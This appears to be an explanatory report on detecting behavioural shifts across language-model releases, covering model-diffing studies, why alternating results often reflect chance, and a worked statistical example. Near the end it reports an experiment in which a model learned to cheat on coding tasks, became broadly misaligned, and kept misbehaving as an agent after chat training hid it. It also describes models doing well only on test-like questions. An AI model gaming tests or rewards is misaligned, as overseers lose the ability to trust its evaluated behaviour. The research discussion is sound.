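Jiang and colleagues also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. One trait that became more common was a personalised offer at the end of an answer, beginning "If you want me to explore", which appeared from GPT-4.1 onwards. This resembles the "If you want…" teaser that OpenAI set out to reduce in March 2026, several months after the paper came out. But they looked for traits that kept increasing from one generation to the next, so a trait that rose and then fell would not qualify. Detecting oscillation therefore requires comparing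 each neighbouring pair of releases.

Search tools can miss a difference that the prompts don't bring out. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested both kinds of search on two models with planted behaviours. Both kinds detected harmful advice in one model but missed that the other model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to the 1,000 prompts.

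The same tools did find an undocumented change between two real versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of a newer preview's.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add a stricter check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One model reads some of the answers and describes a difference between the versions. Another model then uses that description to try to tell which version wrote answers to unseen prompts. A statistical correction limits the share of false findings to about 5%.

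Researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran a search for behavioral differences four times for each. Every run identified the persona from at least one group of prompts, and on average 65% of the groups revealed it. When they compared a model with a version that had been made to forget Harry Potter, the search found no differences in response to 135 groups of personality questions, but about 10 in response to 50 groups of prompts about people and other topics. Finding and testing each proposed difference cost about 9 cents.

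### Why alternating results prove little

If a model's habit never changes and four test results differ only by chance, there are 24 equally likely ways to order the results by size. In 10 of them, or 42%, the results alternate, going up, down and up or the reverse. The chance falls to 27% with five results and 17% with six. These figures come from counting the possible orders, not from a study of real models.

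Results often alternate between rising and falling by chance, because an unusually high result is likely to be followed by a lower one. Someone who tracks 20 unrelated habits over five releases should expect about five of them to alternate throughout, even if nothing has changed.

The choice of versions to compare can also make a default appear to swing. OpenAI announced four changes that made ChatGPT warmer before announcing one that made it more restrained. An account that lists only the turning points makes the tone appear to alternate with every release. The tester should decide in advance which releases to include and report all of them.

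### Five releases of an invented model

Imagine a chatbot whose first release ends 12% of its answers with an unrequested offer of more help. Before the second release, its developer says the rate should be between 4% and 6%. For each release, a tester collects five answers to each of 400 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so suppose these 2,000 answers contain as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

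For rates p₁ and p₂ in two neighbouring releases, the standard error of the change is:

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ 1,000)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change. It is slightly wider than necessary because this version of the formula does not account for the precision gained by comparing answers to the same prompts.

| Release | Rate | 95% interval | Change | 95% interval for change |
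|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 10.0 to 14.0 | | |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.1 to 2.9 | −10.0 | −12.2 to −7.8 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.9 to 3.9 | +0.9 | −0.5 to +2.3 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.5 to 3.3 | −0.5 | −1.9 to +0.9 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 3.7 to 6.5 | +2.7 | +1.0 to +4.4 |

The rate falls, rises, falls and rises again, but only the first and last changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. Both also pass a stricter threshold of 2.5 standard errors, which allows for testing four changes at once. The two small changes in the middle could be noise.

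Release 2 overshot, because its entire interval lies below 4%. Releases 3 and 4 also stayed below the target range. Release 5 is probably back within it, but its interval extends past both ends, and confirming that would take about 2,300 independent answers. So far the series has changed direction only once, with an overshoot followed by a correction. If a sixth release fell back to 2%, that change would also exceed the noise, and the series would count as an oscillation.

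Whether a change counts as an overcorrection depends on the developer's target rate. If the target had been 1% to 3%, release 2 would have been a success and release 5 would have been an unwanted return of the habit.

A trend can be harder to spot because each step may be too small to distinguish from noise. If the rates had been 4.0%, 4.9%, 5.8%, 6.7% and 7.6%, no single change would have exceeded the noise. But the total rise of 3.6 points would have had an interval of 1.6 to 5.6, which would show that the habit had become more common. The tester should therefore compare the first and last releases as well as neighbouring ones.

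### What developers could publish

A developer could settle many of these disputes by publishing a target range for a default before changing it. For sycophancy, the developer would need one range for how often the model yields to unsupported objections and another for how often it accepts good evidence.

Scores for older models would help too, provided the developer runs the current test on them. OpenAI did this in May 2026, and some safety scores changed considerably. A useful report would state whether the old model, the questions or the judge had changed since the first test. It would also include confidence intervals, and the rates as well as the percentage change.

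Developers should also give a reason for each change, because the measured rates could look the same whether a company has changed its target or is correcting an overshoot. For example, a company might make a model warmer because it has decided that users need more warmth, or because the last correction made the model colder than intended.

One objection to outsiders publishing tests is that developers will train on them. Training towards a published target is harmless in itself, since the target describes what the developer wants, but a model may learn to behave well only on questions that resemble the test. Kaplan describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat answers look fine, but it still behaved badly when carrying out tasks as an agent.

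Secret prompts can reveal this kind of narrow improvement. If the rate of unrequested offers falls from 12% to 5% on the public prompts but only from 12% to 11% on the secret ones, the developer has probably corrected the test answers more than the habit. Publishing the target, the scoring rules and a few examples would let outsiders check the method, and using a new secret batch for each release would make it harder to train on the questions.
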